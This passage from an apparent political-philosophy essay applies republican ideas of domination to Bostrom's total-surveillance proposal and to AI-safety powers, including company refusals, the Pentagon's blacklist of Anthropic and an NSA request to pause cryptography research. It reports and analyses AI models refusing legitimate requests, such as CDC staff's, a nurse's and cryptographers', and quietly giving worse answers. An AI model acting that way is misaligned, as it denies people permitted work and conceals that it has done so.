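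He also calculates that watching everyone would take less than 1% of world GDP if the system cost $140 a person each year. Whether it would depends on how GDP is measured. In 2019, when the article appeared, watching about 7.7 billion people would have cost about $1.08 trillion. That was 1.2% of world GDP at market exchange rates (about $87 trillion), but 0.8% of GDP adjusted for purchasing power, which allows for lower prices in poorer countries (roughly $135 trillion). With today's 8.2 billion people and a world economy of roughly $120 trillion, the cost is just under 1% even at market exchange rates.

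Bostrom adds that the system might pay for itself by nearly eliminating many ordinary crimes. But a government that relied on those savings would have a reason to look for more than bomb-making, and the same tag can also detect cannabis, adultery or an illegal strike.

### A thousand innocent people for every attacker

Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would cause mass destruction if they could, whatever the punishment. Suppose the figure is exactly one in a million, so that there are 8,000 would-be attackers among 8 billion people. Suppose also that the software catches all of them and wrongly flags only 0.1% of everyone else, which would be impressive for software that has to guess at intentions. Then:

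- innocent people flagged: 8,000,000,000 × 0.001 ≈ 8 million
- attackers flagged: at most 8,000
- share of flagged people who are attackers: 8,000 ÷ 8,008,000 ≈ 0.1%

Officers would see about 1,000 innocent people for every attacker. If 0.1% were the daily rate rather than the yearly one, the software would have about a 31% chance (1 − 0.999³⁶⁵) of flagging a given innocent person at least once in a year.

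Human review would help. If officers dismissed 99% of the false alarms and missed no attackers, 80,000 innocent people would still be flagged, ten for each attacker. Whether that is tolerable depends on what happens to them next. A voice asking for a better view is unpleasant, but perhaps no worse than an airport search. Prison would be much worse. Bostrom predicts, without endorsing it, that after attacks had ruined a few great cities, the public would probably support jailing a hundred innocent people for every genuine plotter. At that ratio, jailing 8,000 plotters would mean jailing 800,000 innocent people.

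The system might pass Pettit's tough-luck test if its errors were random, because an innocent person could then reasonably put an officer's questions down to bad luck. But errors tend to fall more heavily on some groups. Suppose the false-alarm rate is 1% for a twentieth of the population, perhaps because they speak a language that the software handles badly, and about 0.05% for everyone else. The overall rate is still 0.1%, but half of the 8 million false alarms fall on that twentieth, who are 19 times as likely as other people to hear from an officer. The tough-luck test rules out indifference as well as ill will, and a government that knew these figures and did nothing would be indifferent, even if nobody wished that group harm.

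London's Metropolitan Police use much more accurate software for a much easier task, recognising the faces of people on a list. In the year to September 2025, their live facial recognition cameras scanned more than 3 million faces and produced ten false alerts, eight of them for Black people. Ten alerts are too few to measure bias precisely, but they show how a system with a low overall error rate could still treat people unequally.

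Bostrom's panel of 100 citizens would take some of the decision away from officials, but it could magnify a small prejudice. Suppose a scene is referred when at least ten citizens find it suspicious, and each citizen has an independent 5% chance of finding an innocent scene suspicious. The chance of a referral is then about 3%. If the person in the video belongs to a group that people distrust, and each citizen's chance rises to 15%, the chance of a referral rises to about 94%, more than 30 times as high. Blurring faces wouldn't prevent this if clothes, prayers or an accent revealed the group.

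### Is watching itself an interference?

Suppose, however, that the software makes no mistakes and that every officer is scrupulous. Republicans disagree about whether anything is still wrong.

Quentin Skinner thinks it does. Discussing the American and British mass surveillance that Edward Snowden revealed in 2013, he told the interviewer Richard Marshall that "the mere fact of there being surveillance takes away liberty", because people under surveillance are at the mercy of whoever might use what it reveals. He was rejecting ministers' claim that people who had done nothing wrong had nothing to fear. Promises to use the information only for the common good don't restore that liberty, just as a kindly master's promises don't make a slave free.

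Horňanová (2024), in *How to be free when the state is watching*, argues that a state's likely capacity for mass surveillance can dominate citizens even if it never carries any out. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum makes a similar argument about stored data. According to Schneier (2016), in *Helen Nissenbaum on Regulating Data Collection and Use*, she opposes having governments regulate only how organisations use data and not whether they collect it, because someone who has collected the data already has power over the people it describes.

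Roberts (2019) gives the most careful version in *Privacy in the Republic*. He imagines that somebody reads his browsing history and mentions an embarrassing detail to a friend. A third person overhears but does nothing with the information. If Roberts knows what happened, liberals can explain the harm by saying that he will feel less able to be himself. If he doesn't know, Roberts thinks they have no good explanation. Republicans can say that the eavesdropper has gained a power over him that he doesn't control, whether or not he knows.

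He also gives the real example of a group of large British construction companies that kept a secret database of 3,200 workers they considered troublemakers, apparently with information from the police. An employer who checked the list could refuse someone work without giving the reason. Even workers who had not yet been turned down were at the mercy of the people who kept the list.

The arguments so far treat surveillance as a *source* of power to interfere. But watching can itself count as interference under Pettit's definition, because it can replace or misrepresent an option. If an officer openly listens to two friends, he replaces the option "talk in private" with "talk with an officer listening". If he listens secretly, he misrepresents their option, because they think they are choosing a private conversation when they aren't. This argument applies less clearly, if at all, to recordings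 that a machine stores and no one ever plays. The main objection to those is still the power of whoever could play them.

If surveillance is objectionable only because of the power it gives, safeguards that sufficiently control that power remove the objection. If surveillance is also an interference, some objection remains even when it is perfectly controlled. But it need not dominate anyone, because republicans don't count interference as domination when the people affected control it.

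The philosopher David Archard objects that people who can't act because others know their secrets are incapacitated by their own weak personalities, not by the loss of privacy. Roberts answers with evidence that ordinary people care about privacy. In a survey for a British government committee that reported in 1972, for example, respondents ranked it the most important of seven social and civil rights. That shows the concern is common but not that it is justified. The blacklist is a better answer, because it made confident workers just as unemployable as timid ones.

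### Can people control those who watch them?

A critic might say that surveillance alone never puts someone in another's power. An official who learns that you are planning a protest still needs the authority to stop it, and strong constitutional rights can deny her that authority. Surveillance can also reduce domination. A police officer's body camera protects the people he stops, and an investigation that uncovers a trafficking ring may free its victims from people who actually dominate them.

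This is right as far as it goes, and most republicans seem to accept it. Even Skinner, who says that liberty can be guaranteed only where there is no surveillance, concedes that security may require some. He says that using this power democratically requires that people know in advance which activities are under surveillance, why, and what penalties they could face, and that the bodies carrying it out answer to Parliament, not just the executive. His claim about liberty is best read as applying to surveillance without these controls.

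Roberts thinks that accountability after the fact is not enough, and that citizens control surveillance only if they can help make the rules. He also thinks the people most likely to be watched should be especially well represented. Newell (2014), in *The Massive Metadata Machine*, adds that citizens need the means to watch their government, for example through freedom-of-information laws. After Snowden revealed one surveillance programme, American officials defended it by saying that it collected only *metadata*, such as the numbers people called and how long they talked, not what they said. Citizens could hardly dispute that defence, or even hear it, while the programme was secret.

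But meeting these conditions gets harder as surveillance becomes more complete.

One difficulty is that if the government publishes the patterns its software treats as suspicious, attackers can avoid them. But Skinner requires that people be able to know in advance what is under surveillance. A government could publish only the categories, such as making explosives, and let an independent body inspect the details, perhaps a surveillance court that hears cases in private. Citizens would then depend on the inspectors to tell them if the government had begun interpreting the categories more broadly.

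Some uses of information need no legal authority. A court can release a woman whom an officer has arrested without cause, but it can't easily protect her from an officer who lets her know that he knows about her affair. She may do what he wants even if he never makes a threat she could report.

Most seriously, complete surveillance would weaken the people's control of the state. Lovett and Pettit argue that a group has power only if its members know of one another's willingness to act and share a strategy. Citizens who might resist a bad government have to learn of that willingness by talking. In the Panopticon, officials could listen from the first conversation and speak to each organiser through her tag. Encryption wouldn't help because, as Bostrom points out, the cameras could see whatever people typed. Some groups also need to decide who is in the room, even if they have no secrets. Women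 discussing harassment at work may speak differently with a manager present, however well he behaves. A state that never interrupted any such conversation could still stop an opposition from forming, which is a good reason to think that monitoring on this scale dominates people even if no one abuses it.

*Surveillance, freedom and the republic*, by Hoye and Monaghan, reaches a related conclusion, that the power of surveillance has outgrown the institutions republicans traditionally rely on. They propose a dedicated counter-power against surveillance and stronger privacy protections. According to a summary from the IEET, a technology-ethics institute, they also think existing accounts focus too much on the state. A company that recorded everyone's conversations would raise most of the same problems, and voters couldn't remove its directors.

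Bostrom discusses a compromise in which governments build the surveillance system in advance but leave most of it unused. He argues that a dangerous discovery might give them only hours or days to respond, and nobody could build such a system that quickly. He quotes the writer Julian Sanchez, who imagined compulsory cameras in every home that the police could switch on only with a warrant. Sanchez feared that even if the police obeyed the law scrupulously for years, the cameras would be hard to remove and too powerful a tool if the wrong people gained control of them.

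Police cameras in people's homes don't interfere with anyone while they stay off, so on Berlin's view the householders have not yet lost any freedom. On Pettit's view, it depends on what would stop the police from looking without a warrant. If the cameras won't work without a key held by a judge, the police are under external control. If the only obstacle is a rule in the police handbook, the police can look whenever they choose to ignore it, and Pettit would say they dominate the householders even if they never look.

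Recordings can also outlast the institutions that controlled them. Before the Second World War, Dutch population registers listed people's religion for ordinary administrative reasons. The German occupiers used the registers to find Jews, and they and their collaborators killed about three-quarters of the Jews in the country. An honest registrar and independent courts in 1939 would not have protected the people listed.

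### How people behave when they think someone is watching

People can be dominated without changing their behaviour, but if surveillance makes them cautious, that caution affects whether they can hold the watchers to account. The evidence suggests that surveillance does make people more cautious, though usually modestly.

Snowden's leaks gave researchers a natural experiment, because millions of people learned about surveillance at the same moment. The legal scholar Jonathon Penney examined 32 months of traffic to 48 Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects, such as car bombs and the Taliban. After the leaks in June 2013, views fell by roughly 20% to 30%, depending on the measure, and the earlier upward trend reversed. The economists Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker studied 282 Google search terms in 11 countries and found that searches people thought might get them into trouble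 with the American government fell by a few per cent. Neither study could follow individuals, and interest in terrorism changes for other reasons too. Still, it is hard to think of a better explanation for both results than fear of surveillance, even though reading an encyclopedia is legal.

In an experiment with 255 people, the communication researcher Elizabeth Stoycheff reminded some participants that the government might be monitoring their online activity, then asked how willing they would be to discuss American air strikes on Facebook. The reminder made participants who considered surveillance justified less willing to express a view they thought was unpopular. This was one small study of what people said they would do, but the result is worrying for republicans because the people deterred from speaking were those who trusted the watchers.

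Long exposure may do more damage. The economists Andreas Lichter, Max Löffler and Sebastian Siegloch compared neighbouring East German counties on either side of district borders, where the Stasi, the secret police, had recruited informers at different rates. After reunification, people in the more heavily watched counties trusted strangers less, voted less and earned less. The Stasi abused its power, so the study doesn't show what benign surveillance would do, but it counts against Bostrom's suggestion that total surveillance might foster trust. Bostrom could reply that East Germans feared their neighbours' reports and that cameras would make informers unnecessary.

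### Who is watching in 2025 and 2026?

No government runs anything like the Panopticon, but AI has removed the need for a person to look at the images, which was one of the main practical limits on surveillance.

Democracies differ in how they regulate live facial recognition. Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned the police from using it in public places, except for purposes such as finding a missing person, preventing a specific terrorist threat or locating a suspect in a serious crime. Britain has no such law, and in January 2026 its government announced plans to increase the number of police facial recognition vans from 10 to 50.

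In 2025, US immigration officers began using a phone app called Mobile Fortify to identify people by their faces. According to a government document that journalists obtained, people could not refuse a scan, and the government would keep the photographs for 15 years, even those of citizens. Congressman Bennie Thompson said that officers could trust a match from the app over a birth certificate. If so, a citizen whom the app misidentified could not make an officer accept their birth certificate on the spot, however politely the officer behaved.

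Some monitoring systems single people out by design. In October 2025, OpenAI reported that it had banned a user, apparently linked to the Chinese government, who had asked ChatGPT to help draft a proposal for such a system. It would have compared travel bookings with police records to warn of the movements of Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority, and other people whom the police considered high-risk. It isn't clear that anyone built it, but it would have failed the tough-luck test even if every warning had been accurate.

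### Watching materials instead of people

Bostrom also discusses much narrower measures. For example, governments could require people to order DNA from a few closely monitored companies instead of letting anyone buy a machine that makes it. They could also track dangerous materials, check the backgrounds of staff in certain laboratories and make suppliers verify their customers.

Such measures produce far fewer false alarms because they cover far fewer people. Suppose that all 8,000 would-be attackers had to order DNA and that 10 million people ordered it each year. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, screening would flag about 10,000 innocent customers, or 1.25 per attacker instead of a thousand. A mistake would also do less harm, since the company could hold an order while the customer explained what it was for. A rejected customer might still lose months of work and would need somebody independent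 to appeal to, but the supplier would not be monitoring her private conversations.

This approach works only when an attack needs something unusual. It would fail against Bostrom's household bombs, or against a dangerous AI system that ran on an ordinary laptop. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković argues that researchers could map possible technologies and identify the dangerous ones before anybody invents them. Even a rough map would help governments choose which materials to watch, though it could hardly rule out surprises.

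Ćirković also questions whether the number of would-be attackers is fixed. In Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, Ye Wenjie sees Red Guards beat her father to death during China's Cultural Revolution, comes to despise humanity and invites aliens to invade. Ćirković suggests that totalitarian rule turns a significant number of people into would-be destroyers, so oppressive surveillance could create some of the danger it is meant to prevent. If surveillance raised the number of attackers from one in a million to three in a million, it would have to stop two-thirds of them to leave the world as safe as before. Any estimate of its benefits should allow for this effect, although a novel isn't evidence of how often it happens, and even a correct guess would apply more to brutal surveillance than to milder kinds.

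### Revealing only whether someone broke a rule

It may also be possible to watch everyone while learning very little about them. Airports scan every bag, for example, but staff open only the ones the scanner picks out. Cryptography allows more ambitious versions. In 2010, the FBI identified two American bank robbers by looking for a phone that had been near several of the banks, and collected more than 150,000 people's numbers in the process. The computer scientists Aaron Segal, Bryan Ford and Joan Feigenbaum later designed a way to compare encrypted lists of phone numbers so that the police would learn only which numbers appeared on all of them.

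Bostrom calls the general idea *structured transparency*. Several independent bodies would have to give permission before the system could operate, and each decision-maker would see only the information she legitimately needed. He thinks there may be no fundamental barrier to building such a system but leaves open how likely anyone is to succeed.

Suppose each person's tag processed its own video and sent a signal only if the wearer began assembling a weapon. Officers would learn nothing about anyone's affairs, illnesses or politics, so they would have nothing to hint at. It would also be harder to use the system to single people out, as long as everyone's tag ran the same software and outsiders could verify this. This design seems a large improvement on the original Panopticon.

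But it does little to limit officials' discretionary power. If officials could update the tags, they could replace the rule about weapons with one about attending a banned meeting. The tag would still reveal only whether the wearer had broken the rule, but that would be enough for them to arrest her. So the public would need to control changes to the rules at least as tightly as access to the recordings. For example, a legislature could approve each new rule in public, and the tags could accept only software signed by several independent bodies.

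Requiring several bodies to give permission before anyone can look at a recording protects the wearer, much as requiring several governments to agree on a shutdown protects a chip owner. But Bostrom's worst cases may leave officers only minutes to act. A system could let them act without permission in an emergency if it automatically notified the other bodies of what they had done. Officers who wanted to spy on a critic could not then do so without alerting people with the power to stop them, though perhaps only after the officers had first looked at a recording.

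### States that refuse on grounds of liberty

Bostrom argues that in some circumstances no country could be allowed to opt out. He imagines a biological technology so powerful that a single malicious use could start a pandemic that killed billions. He thinks it would then be unacceptable for even one state to lack the means to prevent misuse. A state that refused because it valued personal freedom, or because its constitution protected privacy, would in his view be a "delinquent member of the international community," even if its institutions were admirable in other ways. He compares such a state to a failed state that harbours pirates. He says that an effective global authority could compel every state to do its part.

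His arithmetic is hard to dispute if the premise is true. If one person in a million would attempt an attack, the world has about 8,000 would-be attackers, and governments would have to stop more than 7,999 of them to keep the expected number of successful attacks below one. A single country of 10 million people that stopped none of its roughly ten attackers would be enough to make that effort fail, and other attackers could move there.

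Republicans can't just answer that the country is free to make its own laws. Even if its citizens freely voted for their privacy law, a state that lets its residents endanger billions of foreigners imposes a grave risk on people who have no say in it, as the self-driving car companies do in Arizona.

It doesn't follow that the neighbours may impose the Panopticon. Bostrom requires surveillance "or whatever other mechanisms are necessary" to prevent misuse almost perfectly, so a state that achieved the same safety by restricting its DNA-synthesis machines to a few supervised laboratories wouldn't be delinquent on his account. A treaty could therefore specify the result each state must achieve, let inspectors test whether the state has achieved it, and leave the method to the state's citizens.

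The case for compulsion also depends on the danger being real, and someone has to judge whether it is. Bostrom remarks that his hypothesis would be satisfied if one superpower became dominant enough to impose a scheme on everyone else in an emergency. That superpower would decide what counted as an emergency, and people in other countries could not vote on its decision, challenge it in court or move out of its reach. A body that gave every state at risk a voice, and that had to publish its evidence and renew its orders regularly, would be slower and might not be able to publish everything. But it would give a country that had refused the scheme on grounds of liberty a chance to show that it had found another way to deal with the danger.

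## Can people contest the safety powers that companies and governments already use?

The company behind a commercial AI model can already check what its users ask for, refuse to help them and close their accounts. Governments, in turn, have power over these companies. In 2026, the US government blacklisted one of them and reportedly asked several to pause a line of research. The blacklisted company could go to court, but most of the people these powers affect are in no position to do so.

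### What a company can do to its users

A company decides how its model should behave before anyone uses it. Anthropic, for example, trains its model Claude to follow a document it calls a constitution. The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), an appeals ruling about the blacklist, quotes Jared Kaplan describing the contents as "a set of normative principles, like balancing helpfulness against harm avoidance." Users see the model's answers but can rarely tell which principle influenced a given answer.

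Other safeguards work while people are using the model. According to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California in a parallel case, the commercial version of Claude has software that detects harmful activity as it happens and can sometimes intervene. Users must also accept a policy that lists forbidden uses. A company can suspend the account of anyone it thinks has broken its rules.

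Companies also give some customers wider access than others, and whoever runs such a scheme decides who counts as trustworthy. Anthropic made a version of Claude called Claude Gov for national security agencies, and allowed the Pentagon to use Claude for work that its commercial policy restricts, including offensive cyber operations. OpenAI gives wider access to security teams through a programme that Hugging Face joined after the July break-in.

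Many refusals take away nothing that republicans want to protect, since nobody has a basic liberty to get help with a nerve agent. But the same safeguards stop people doing legitimate work. In 2025, the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the American public health agency, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. A graduate student with the same questions could have met the same refusals without having anyone at Anthropic to call.

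### What a refused user can do

Suppose that a nurse who is preparing a course on overdoses asks ChatGPT about lethal doses. The model refuses. She rephrases the question several times, and OpenAI suspends her account. Under OpenAI's terms for American consumers, as they stood in 2025, her options were roughly these:

1. She had no formal way to challenge the refusal itself. She could only rephrase the question or send feedback.
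2. She could appeal against the suspension by writing to OpenAI's support team.
3. If the support team turned her down, she could go to a small claims court or to arbitration, in which a private arbitrator takes the place of a judge. She could not join other users in a class action. (She could have kept her right to an ordinary lawsuit, but only by opting out of arbitration within 30 days of opening her account.)
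4. If she won, she could generally recover no more than $100 or what she had paid in the previous 12 months, whichever was greater. For a subscription of $20 a month, that is $240.

The support team works for OpenAI, so it isn't an external control. An arbitrator is external, but the terms allowed OpenAI to suspend anyone it determined had broken its rules or could cause harm, so the arbitrator would mostly check whether OpenAI had followed a rule that left the decision to OpenAI.

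Social media users in the European Union have more ways to contest a suspension. Under the Digital Services Act, a platform that suspends someone has to give reasons, and the user can take the dispute to an independent body, although that body's decision doesn't bind the platform.

### Who is the coercer when a model refuses?

Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, imagine an AI assistant that won't buy meat for its owner because of the values its makers gave it. They distinguish this from authority, such as a teacher's power to give pupils instructions they ought to follow. Because the assistant doesn't instruct anyone to give up meat, they ask whether its refusal coerces the owner by restricting his freedom to act as he wants.

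If it does, they argue, the coercer is the person or organisation that set the limits, and the AI is only the means. They compare an abusive relationship in which one partner restricts what the other can do with her bank account. This seems right, and it matters in practice, because a company can't excuse a refusal by saying that the model made the decision. (It is harder to say who is responsible for a refusal that the company neither intended nor foresaw.)

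Whether the owner is coerced depends on his alternatives. Steingrüber and Baum say that if he can easily use another assistant or go to the shop himself, he is no more coerced than someone whose local supermarket sells only vegan food. But he might be coerced if that assistant had become the standard way to shop and buying meat without it took great effort.

Some people argue that the public should choose the values of AI models because reasonable people disagree about values and nobody can prove who is right. On this view, a company can't justify its choice simply by calling it correct, but a fair democratic procedure might justify one. Steingrüber and Baum find several gaps in this argument. People may agree on so little that the resulting values would hardly constrain a model, and somebody has to choose the voting rules before anyone can vote. Making sure that models with different values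 are always available may also be a simpler way to avoid coercion. They suggest a mixture of expert judgement and public participation, with safeguards against monopolies and against models that all have much the same values.

Steingrüber and Baum ask whether an AI assistant's owner can get his meat. A republican such as Pettit would also ask whether the company could stop him whenever it liked. An assistant that now buys whatever its owner wants may refuse after an update. Even so, the two tests will often give the same result, because an owner who can easily leave has little reason to fear the update.

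A user can switch to another model only if he knows that the first one refused his request. If it quietly gives him a worse answer instead of openly declining, it misrepresents his options, which is interference by Pettit's definition, and he may never find out that he had a reason to leave.

### Can users go elsewhere?

Switching providers, the usual answer to complaints about company power, helps dissatisfied users only if the companies don't all make the same mistakes. The same is true of cloud companies' customer checks. Suppose three companies each wrongly refuse 10% of legitimate requests. If their errors are independent, a user who tries all three will fail only 0.1% of the time (0.1³), but if all three apply the same rule, she will still fail 10% of the time.

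The reply looks weaker for people who study encryption. In a joint statement that Anthropic (2026) posted on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI said they were strengthening safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. The companies point out that honest cryptographers also test ciphers by trying to break them. If Claude now refuses to help a doctoral student in the field, ChatGPT may well refuse too. She could still run a freely downloadable model, as Hugging Face did to investigate the July break-in, if she can find one good enough and afford the hardware.

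These limits may be justified. If one company refused to help people break encryption and another agreed, criminals would use the second. A safeguard against grave harm therefore works only if every capable provider has it. But then honest users who are blocked by mistake can't switch to another provider.

The conflict is less severe than it sounds because companies can differ over subjects such as meat, politics and gendered language without endangering anyone. When a danger does require the same limit everywhere, users can't avoid it by switching companies, so they need a way to challenge the limit. A public rule would give them more to challenge than similar decisions by several companies.

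Switching doesn't help people who never chose the system. Maas (2024), in *Making Sense of Digital Domination*, examines AI in health care, finance, the courts and public administration. People need these services to exercise their basic liberties. For example, someone who doesn't get medical treatment may be unable to work. Maas argues that citizens who depend on these AI systems are subject to the uncontrolled power of the systems and of those who develop and deploy them.

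She wants laws that give citizens "participation teeth," meaning ways to force developers to take their input into account. She doesn't think that making AI explain its decisions would be enough, because a dictator who told his subjects when, how and why he would interfere with them would still be a dictator. She also thinks that consulting the public isn't enough if developers can ignore the answers.

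Maas is probably too quick to call this power uncontrolled. In many countries, people who are denied benefits can already appeal to a tribunal, whether or not the benefits office used AI. But an appeal does little good if the tribunal can't find out why the software rejected the claim, or if it habitually trusts the software's score. Maas's argument is most convincing in cases like that, where people have a legal right to appeal but can't use it effectively. It applies less well to a chatbot with several good rivals.

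### The Pentagon's blacklist

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon began with the company's power to restrict how a customer used Claude. In July 2025, the Pentagon awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn, it told the company to remove its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of the restrictions but would not allow lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans.

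On 24 February 2026, Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War (the administration's name for the Secretary of Defense), gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, which in law means a risk that someone will sabotage or subvert government systems. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without restrictions, on the ground that Claude was essential to national security.

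Hegseth said other suppliers would never hold "any veto power" over his department. Republican theorists should take that complaint seriously, since voters didn't choose Anthropic to supervise the armed forces. But he also said he had many other suppliers to choose from. By Steingrüber and Baum's test, Anthropic's limits did not coerce the Pentagon, because it could get what it wanted elsewhere.

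Anthropic refused. On 27 February, President Trump called it a "radical left, woke company" and ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even business unrelated to the military. The formal designation followed within days. According to Clearinghouse's *Case*, a summary of the litigation, Anthropic told the court that it could lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars.

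The Pentagon had relied on two statutes, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its speech and had given it no proper chance to respond beforehand. The government's entire written justification was a four-page memo, produced after two of the three actions it was meant to support. Officials had backed away from the claim that Anthropic kept hidden access to Claude once the military was using it, which left the argument that they couldn't trust a company that criticised them in the press. MeriTalk reports that Lin permanently blocked the designation but left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier by lawful means.

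On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation under the other statute by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the restrictions Anthropic builds into Claude had more than once stopped it from performing tasks for government users. There had also been a dispute about whether the contract allowed the military to use Claude in an operation abroad, so the Pentagon couldn't be sure that Claude would work when needed. In his view, the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term rather than for its opinions about AI regulation, and it was enough that the company could contest the decision promptly afterwards.

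The rulings can both stand because they concern different statutes, but the judges saw the dispute very differently. Lin found that the two disputed limits existed only in the contract, because Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them on the military. She also treated the CDC's trouble with Claude as an ordinary fault that Anthropic had helped to fix. On those facts, it is hard to see the company as a potential saboteur. Katsas was more concerned with whether a military can rely on a product whose maker might train it to refuse. That worry is reasonable, but it applies to every AI company, and the government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier than other models of its kind.

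Pettit's tough-luck test helps distinguish the Pentagon's decision to stop buying Claude from its ban on unrelated business with contractors. An army that wants no restrictions would have stopped buying Claude even if every official had admired Anthropic, so losing the contract was tough luck. The company's lawyer more or less accepted this, arguing that the government could simply decline to buy the model without attaching a damaging label, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). The ban is much harder to explain without ill will.

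On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. In its petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors even where there is no evidence of hostility. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) warns that the ruling widens what can count as a supply-chain risk and leaves contractors uncertain. CCIA, a technology trade association, had filed a brief supporting Anthropic, but its concern is fair. If a contractor can be labelled a supply-chain risk for refusing a contract term, it has reason to agree to terms it thinks are wrong.

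The court had not announced a decision by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably rehear the case, citing three major cases since 2018 in which it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive. Congress may also act. *Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War Summary Judgment* (2026) reported in July that the next defence bill would bar the Pentagon from designating an American company a supply-chain risk for declining contract terms.

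Anthropic was able to contest the Pentagon's power in court, with mixed results. It won in California after 171 days and lost in Washington after 200. In April, the appeals court refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case, partly because it saw only a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company."

Other people had less protection. Under the statute in the Washington case, only a party that the government has notified can seek review, and only in that court and within 60 days. If a small software firm lost a defence contract because it had built its product on Claude, and the government never notified the firm, the firm would apparently have to hope that Anthropic won.

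### A request from the NSA

The National Security Agency (NSA), which eavesdrops and breaks codes for the US government, seems to have got AI companies to restrict some research without any formal order. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that AI companies had been talking privately to the government since the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told it of unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help to break encryption. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) relays the *New York Times*' account that the agency then asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause such research and leave any further work to a small team that coordinated with the NSA.

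*NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, adds that Google also paused and that Anthropic's work had been on hold since October. VandeHei is less sure that every company complied. In their joint statement, Anthropic and OpenAI say that they reported the weaknesses promptly, restricted access to the findings and consulted the government closely on what to disclose and when. They don't mention a request to pause, but they cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

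The NSA's request was not interference if companies could safely refuse it, and nobody has reported a threat. Sam Altman has said publicly that the government is right to make these decisions. But the request came from a government that had tried to cut Anthropic off from every defence contractor for saying no. A company that remembered this might comply with a polite request even if nobody intended it as a threat. By the eyeball test, Anthropic has good reason for some deference, at least until the courts settle how far such designations can go.

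The NSA, according to Reuters' sources, is considering rules that would require security clearances for sensitive cryptography work, limit what commercial users can do and let the agency see significant findings first. Reuters couldn't establish whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them. VandeHei says the government already examines unreleased models more closely than the public knows and has rejected or pulled back several. He compares this to "a secret regulatory regime," but approves of it.

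There are good reasons for some secrecy. Publishing the details of a flaw in encryption would help thieves and spies, and a public hearing could take months. The companies also say that the findings pose no immediate threat, and on 2 December the NSA publicly urged everyone to move to newer encryption that the weaknesses don't affect. But the NSA's job includes reading other people's encrypted messages, so it could use a weakness that it knew about before anyone else. That is a reason to have someone outside the agency check how long it keeps a finding secret.

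An outsider would have trouble finding anything to challenge, because there is no published order behind the request. American courts do limit informal pressure. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court held that officials may not coerce private companies into suppressing speech for them. But four weeks later, in *Murthy v. Missouri*, it turned away social media users who said that officials had pressed platforms to remove posts, because they couldn't show that the officials had caused the particular harms they complained of. The doctoral student refused by a chatbot would face the same problem with less evidence. Congress's intelligence committees could question the NSA in private, which is a real check, but she couldn't start that process or learn the result.

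### The five questions

The table applies the five questions for safety regimes to each power. The company column covers an ordinary chatbot user, and the NSA column covers outsiders such as the student.

| Question | Company safeguards | Pentagon's blacklist | NSA's request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does anyone outside check the power? | Partly: competitors and arbitrators | Yes: courts and Congress | Barely: perhaps Congress, in private |
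| Can people leave? | Usually, unless rivals share the same limit | Partly: Anthropic has other customers | Hardly: the leading companies reportedly all paused |
| Is it unable to single people out? | No: a company can suspend one account | No: it hit one company | No: it went to selected companies |
| Do the governed share in choosing the rules? | No | Partly: an elected Congress wrote the statutes | No |
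| Can an affected person challenge a decision and win? | Rarely, except by persuading the company | Anthropic could, and won in one court | No clear way |

None of the three powers passes every question. The blacklist did by far the most visible damage, yet it does best in the table because the government had to notify Anthropic, give reasons and defend them before judges. The NSA's request was much gentler and may have been wise, but outsiders have almost no control over it. Ranking the powers by how much they interfered would reverse the order.

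### What it costs to go to court

Anthropic had advantages that few people share. Its opening brief in the appeals court was 12,890 words long, with four volumes of documents. Ten people sat at its table for the California hearing in July. More than a dozen groups, including 149 former judges, filed briefs supporting it in Washington. The appeals court turned away a one-page brief from a private individual, who wasn't a party to the case and had no right to be heard in it. But even someone with a grievance of their own would struggle to match what Anthropic filed.

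Many people could afford the $405 it costs to file a civil case in a federal court, but a lawyer costs far more. At $400 an hour, a modest case that took 100 hours would cost $40,000, over 160 times what the suspended nurse could recover from OpenAI. She could use a small claims court cheaply and without a lawyer, but such courts mostly award money, and she wants her account back.

Someone who sues the federal government has a little more help. If she wins and the government's position was not substantially justified, the government may have to pay some of her legal fees. But she has to find a lawyer who will wait for the money, and the government pays none of her fees if she loses. Civil liberties groups take some cases for free, usually ones that could set a precedent.

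People can also share the cost of a lawsuit. If 10,000 users had the same complaint about their suspensions, they could split a $400,000 lawsuit and pay $40 each. OpenAI's terms ruled out such joint lawsuits for anyone who hadn't opted out of arbitration within the first 30 days, long before most users would have had a reason to sue.

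## Is a benevolent, aligned AI overseer still a dominator?

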